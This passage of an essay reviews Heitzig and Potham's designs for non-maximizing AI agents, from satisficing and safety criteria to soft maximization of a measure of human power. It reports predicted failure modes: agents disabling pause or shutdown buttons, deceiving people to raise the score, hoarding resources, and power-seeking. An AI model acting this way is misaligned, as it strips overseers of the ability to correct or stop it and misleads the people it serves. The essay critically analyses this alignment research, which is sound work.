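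Heitzig prefers safety criteria to the random choice used in quantilization, for two reasons. First, there are too many policies to rank, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Two actions in each of 100 states already give about 10^30 policies. Second, unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare. If 30% of acceptable plans are dangerous, an agent that picks one at random has a 30% chance of picking a dangerous one. Dima and colleagues still see some value in randomness, since a random action is unlikely to be "special in a harmful way".

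### Maximizing the chance of success

Robert Miles, whose videos had persuaded Cale, raises the same problem that Herd saw in the goal of a billion paperclips. An agent with a modest goal may still maximize its chance of achieving it, and go to extremes to do so. A butler that is 99% certain of delivering one cup of tea could buy a spare kettle, then post a guard at the kitchen door, then take over the local power station, each time for a slightly better chance of success.

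Heitzig answers that this happens only if the agent has to maximize the probability of success. To stop optimization from returning "through the backdoor", their design sets the goal as an expected value within a given range, or as a success probability sufficiently far below 100%. If ordinary tea-making succeeds 96% of the time and the butler needs only 95%, it has no reason to look for a more reliable method.

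This removes the incentive for extreme plans but does not forbid them, because a plan with a 99.99% chance of success also satisfies "at least 95%". The safety criteria have to steer the agent away from such plans. The target also fails to prevent maximizing if 95% is the most the butler can achieve, so whoever sets it needs some idea of what is achievable.

### Power-seeking without maximizing

A broader challenge comes from Turner's dissertation, which extends the earlier theorems about power-seeking to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that pursue different outcomes when somebody changes their settings. If most outcomes require power, most settings will lead the agent to seek it. Heitzig accepts that such results apply to satisficers and quantilizers as well as maximizers.

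The fork shows why. Suppose two of the four outcomes are acceptable and an onlooker considers every pair equally likely. Three of the six possible pairs include A. An agent that picks one of its two acceptable outcomes at random goes left half the time in those three cases, or a quarter of the time overall. It takes the wider road on the right the other three quarters of the time, exactly as often as a maximizer would.

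Heitzig's answer is to replace the random choice with explicit safety criteria. An agent that prefers the narrow road whenever it suffices goes left in all three cases that include A:

| How the agent chooses | How often it takes the wider road |
|---|---|
| Maximizes | 3/4 |
| Picks an acceptable outcome at random | 3/4 |
| Uses disordering potential with *β* = 1 | 5/8 |
| Takes the narrow road whenever it suffices | 1/2 |

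The last two agents do better because they consider how many options each road leaves open, not only which outcomes are acceptable. Turner has also claimed that no scheme based on expected utility can avoid the tendency to seek power. Heitzig replied that they had not seen a proof, and suspected that Turner's argument assumes a random choice among policies.

The strict preference in the last row amounts to minimizing a risk score, which Dima and colleagues advise against, so an agent that follows their advice gives up some of the benefit. Even the strict preference cannot bring the figure below 1/2, because in half of the pairs both outcomes are on the right. If the right road led to 99 outcomes and only two of the 100 were acceptable, the narrow road would suffice in two cases out of 100. Safety criteria help most when the goal is broad enough for the agent to meet it without much power.

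Heitzig does not think avoiding maximization is enough to make an agent safe, partly because some goals are harmful however the agent pursues them. When a commenter raised the case of an agent ordered to make a trillion paperclips, Heitzig replied that it should refuse, because the task would probably conflict with other people's goals. Heitzig also thought that the most powerful systems might need a human jury to approve their plans. An agent that never maximizes could also get another system to maximize for it, a possibility that the project left for later.

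## 2025 and 2026: softly maximizing human power

The 2024 designs rely on people to set a suitable goal for each task. In 2025 Heitzig instead proposed a single objective for general use. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an agent that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain whatever goals they might have. The agent chooses by soft maximization, so it is more likely to take higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the best one.

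The proposal avoids defining welfare, which the 2023 agenda described as hopeless. It also avoids guessing what people want, since their goals change and are hard to infer from their behavior. The agent only needs a world model that predicts what people would do if they had a given goal.

### Counting attainable goals

A goal here is any condition that a person might want the world to meet, such as a cup of tea on the table. For each possible goal *g*, the agent estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would attain it if they wanted it. The estimate allows for mistakes, habits, missing information and other people's behavior. The person's power is then

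*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)², summed over all possible goals *g*,

and its unit is the bit. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Doubling the number of goals adds one bit.

Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less. Two buttons that each produce a different outcome for certain give a person 2 × 1² = 2 effective goals, or one bit. If each button instead produces one of its own two outcomes, each with probability 1/2, there are four possible outcomes but only 4 × (1/2)² = 1 effective goal, or zero bits. Without the squares, both pairs of buttons would be worth one bit.

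Because people make mistakes, having more options doesn't always give them more power. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With two options, they choose correctly 20 times out of 21, and their power is 0.86 bits. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. They present this as an advantage over an older measure called "empowerment", which tracks how much a person's actions influence what happens and favors as many options as possible. But with 19 options, this person picks the right one only 20 times out of 38. A patient choosing among 19 medicines would surely prefer a shorter list, so more power in this sense can leave people worse off.

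### Adding up people

To score a whole population, the agent adds up 1/2^*W* over all people, raises the sum to the power 1.1, and makes the result negative, so a score closer to zero is better. A person with no bits of power adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit adds 1/2, and a person with ten bits adds about 0.001. The agent therefore gains most by helping the people with the least power. It then sums these scores over time, giving later moments less weight.

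Heitzig and Potham wanted to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have one bit of power each, each person's share of the sum is 1/2, so the sum is 1. Taking away one person's last bit raises that person's share to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains.

This protection weakens when there are more people. Three people with one bit each have a sum of 1.5. If the agent takes one person's last bit and gives the other two 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. A parameter *ξ*, which Heitzig and Potham set to 1, controls how strongly the formula favors the people with the least power. *ξ* would have to be about 20 to protect one person's last bit against any gains to a million others with one bit each.

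### How soft the choice is

Each action *a* has an expected long-term score *Q*(*a*), which is negative. The agent takes the action with a probability proportional to

(−*Q*(*a*))^(−*β*),

where a larger *β* brings it closer to full maximization. Heitzig and Potham used *β* = 5 in their experiment. If one action has a value of −1 and another −2, their weights are 1 and 1/32, so the agent takes the better one 32 times out of 33, or about 97% of the time. If the values are −1 and −1.1, it takes the better one only 62% of the time.

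Heitzig and Potham keep *β* finite partly so that the agent explores and improves its world model. They also want to limit the damage if their measure misses an important aspect of power. A full maximizer might drive that aspect to an extreme, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. At *β* = 5 this is a weak safeguard. If an error gives a harmful action a value of −1 and the harmless alternative is worth −2, the agent chooses the harmful action 97% of the time, while a maximizer would always choose it. Unlike quantilization, the rule also doesn't guarantee a limit on expected harm.

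A soft agent sometimes takes a worse action even when its scores are right. If it faces the choice between −1 and −2 a hundred times, it has a 95% chance of taking the worse action at least once. Heitzig and Potham discuss a switch that destroys the world, which an agent with a finite *β* will sometimes press by mistake. They suggest that the agent could assume a small *β* when it plans, to stay away from such switches, and use a larger *β* when it acts.

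### The locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square cells, with one robot and one human. A locked door blocked the human's way to a green square that the human wanted to reach. The robot didn't know this goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. It learned by trial and error, and its only reward came from the human's power.

In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door, and then move out of the way so that the human could pass. Opening the door let the human reach more cells, which raised the human's power whichever cell the human wanted.

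The result shows that an agent can learn to be useful without knowing what a person wants. It is weak evidence about safety, because the robot couldn't raise its score by doing harm in the test environment. Heitzig and Potham also didn't compare soft with full maximization, so the test can't show whether soft maximization helped.

The experiment had only one human, so it also couldn't test the formula for adding up people's power. That matters because Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) that maximizing one person's empowerment can disempower another. Heitzig and Potham's formula counts everybody and favors the weakest, which should reduce this danger, but the three-person example shows that using it can still mean sacrificing somebody.

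### A second version

Heitzig and Potham had chosen parts of the 2025 formula for convenience. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, lists properties that a measure of power should have and proves which formulas have them. For example, a new goal that the person cannot attain should leave their power unchanged, and the power a person has in two unrelated areas of life should add up. Together, seven such properties imply the logarithm of a sum in which each probability has an exponent greater than 1. They don't imply that the exponent is 2, so Heitzig and Potham give separate arguments for that choice.

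The proofs are only as convincing as the properties. One of them, neutrality, requires the measure to treat all goals alike. If a person who can attain eight goals loses the ability to leave the house but gains two more television channels, their measured power rises from log₂ 8 to log₂ 9 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the related problem that a list of possible goals may contain many variants of one goal and few of another.

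The new version also discounts delays more fully. Suppose a person gives the agent an order but errs 10% of the time, and each step of waiting reduces the value of success by 1%. If the agent obeys at once, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.891. If it first asks for one confirmation, this rises to 0.964, and with two confirmations it falls to 0.958. The agent therefore asks once, whereas in the 2025 version it asked twice.

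The soft rule is essentially the same, but Heitzig and Potham now state it in bits. Each additional bit of expected long-term power makes an action 2^*β* times as likely, which is again 32 times for *β* = 5. They drop the gridworld and leave testing to a companion paper. They also call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach and look for failures.

### Behavior that people may not want

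Both papers predict that the agent will follow instructions, respect social norms and make binding commitments. But they also predict that it will protect itself, because people would lose its help if it were gone. It will therefore usually disable a button that destroys it, and sometimes one that only pauses it.

A working pause button gives a person one more thing they can bring about, but each pause deprives them of the agent's help. In the 2026 example, a person can effectively attain 100 goals with the agent's help and 90 without it. The agent leaves the button enabled only if it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in 11. By the same equations, this limit falls as the agent becomes more useful, to about one in 100 if the person can attain only 50 goals without help and less than one in 500 if they can attain only 10.

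This is a serious problem because the agent uses its own world model to judge how useful it is. An agent that greatly overestimates how much it helps would disable the button just when people need it. The calculation assumes full maximization, so a softly maximizing agent would sometimes leave the button on, but only by chance.

The agent might also deceive people. In one example from 2025, two people can each cooperate or defect. If they know what to expect from each other, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has only a 1/3 chance. If the agent makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance. The formula gives this result a higher value because it favors the weaker person.

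In another example, the agent opens boxes of switches and hands over the ones with labels that people can read. It keeps the rest, which are the majority, and so ends up with more power than the person it is helping. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power, but this defense depends on their measure of human power being right.

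### Does this break the 2024 rule?

Long-term human power is a function of the state or history of the world, so an agent that fully maximized it would break the 2024 rule against maximizing any such function.

The soft agent is harder to classify. It calculates a probability for each action from a formula and then chooses at random using those probabilities, so it doesn't search for the maximum and carry it out. Unlike the 2024 agent, it doesn't even need to compute a maximizing policy. Heitzig's 2023 reply to Cale also answers the objection that the soft rule is the exact solution to a maximization problem, in which the agent adds a bonus for randomness to its expected score in bits.

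The new agent thus follows the rule literally but lacks much of what made the earlier design modest. The tea-making butler had no reason to exceed its upper limit, while the power-increasing agent has no upper limit and always treats more human power as better. The 2024 design used a soft preference only to choose the safer of several actions that already met a limited goal. In 2025 the soft preference became the whole decision rule, which is practically the same as maximizing when *β* is large enough.

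Heitzig explained the reasoning in an October 2025 talk with the same title as the first paper. He said that an agent that fully maximized the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its world model and this definition of power. Heitzig still recommends soft maximization because the model may be wrong and the measure may leave out aspects of power.

This is a considerable change from 2023, when Heitzig wanted no powerful agent to optimize for any objective. Now the objective provides most of the safety, and softness guards against errors in the objective. The 2023 argument was about such errors, and in 2026 Heitzig and Potham wrote that their metrics "will almost certainly miss" some subtle aspects of power. Fully maximizing the measure would therefore still be inherently unsafe by the standard of the SatisfIA announcement.

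The remaining claim is that getting power slightly wrong is safer than getting welfare slightly wrong. This has some merit, because people who keep many options can often repair damage that the agent failed to foresee. But the disabled buttons are a reason to doubt it, since disabling them removes one of the most important means of repair.

Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of *β* as a trade-off between two risks. If *β* is too small, the agent too often takes actions that reduce human power even by its own measure. If *β* is too large, it too often takes actions that only seem to increase human power. They don't say what value would be right for a powerful agent.

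Heitzig and Potham also mention using the measure as a constraint, which is closer to the aspirations of 2024. The agent could rule out any action after which expected long-term human power would be worse than if today's level continued forever, then do what its user wants among the remaining actions. It would not have to keep increasing human power, but it might still maximize something else within the constraint, and sometimes no action might satisfy the constraint. They analyze only the soft rule in detail.

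### Hard-coded or trained decisions

All these designs assume that people write the decision rule. The most capable AI systems of 2026 instead learn how to decide during training, and Heitzig has tried giving one of them the new objective. He reported this in response to a post by Davidson and MacAskill (2026), *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, which argues that AI should sometimes help people without being asked, as a driver might stop at the scene of a crash.

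In a comment on the post in spring 2026, Heitzig described a bot that they run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions tell it "to increase (not to maximize!)" a measure of long-term human empowerment. Heitzig was impressed by how well the bot could reason about this purpose in hundreds of posts on Moltbook, a social network for bots. But it often told people that it was trying to maximize human empowerment.

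This anecdote is about one bot and what it wrote, not how it chose its actions. People also say "maximize" loosely when they mean "increase". Still, the bot repeatedly got wrong the one distinction its instructions marked with an exclamation point. Heitzig conceded that better models might not do this, but remained very skeptical that anyone could verify the safety of a system whose decision-making is "grown or learned".

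Heitzig would rather combine trained and hard-coded parts. A trained world model predicts what each action would lead to, and a hard-coded procedure discards actions that carry more than a small risk of reducing human power. Other trained components score the remaining actions for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A hard-coded rule then combines the scores and makes a soft choice. Human power is a constraint here, as in the alternative the August paper mentions. Heitzig concedes that such systems are not yet as useful or impressive as trained ones.

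Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks on this subject in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about training. He argues that an AI system can be safe if training gives it motivations that lead it to reject rogue options, such as escaping human control, even if its motivations are otherwise unlike a human's. If he is right, nobody has to write down an objective that is safe to maximize. A related proposal from 2026 is to satisfy the preferences of AI systems that take few resources to satisfy, so that a system has less to gain from going rogue. In both approaches, training still produces motivations that nobody specified exactly, and the aim is to make them harmless. Heitzig objects that nobody can check well enough whether this has worked.

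Maier, Maier and David (2025) give a reason to share that doubt in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that AI systems almost never end up satisfying the objective they were trained on, because the model has limited capacity, the training data are incomplete, and training stops short of the best solution. Developers often assume otherwise. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail to recognize an insect against an unusual background. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developers want. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will turn harmful, Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems.

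Their argument supports Heitzig's distrust of trained decision-making, but it also complicates the case against maximizers. A system that doesn't reliably satisfy its training objective isn't maximizing it, so showing that the objective would be dangerous to maximize doesn't establish what the system will do. The hard-coded design is open to the same errors because its world model is also trained. Heitzig and Potham warn that a "convenient" but inaccurate world model could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. The decision rule would then choose actions that take power away from people, even while working exactly as written.
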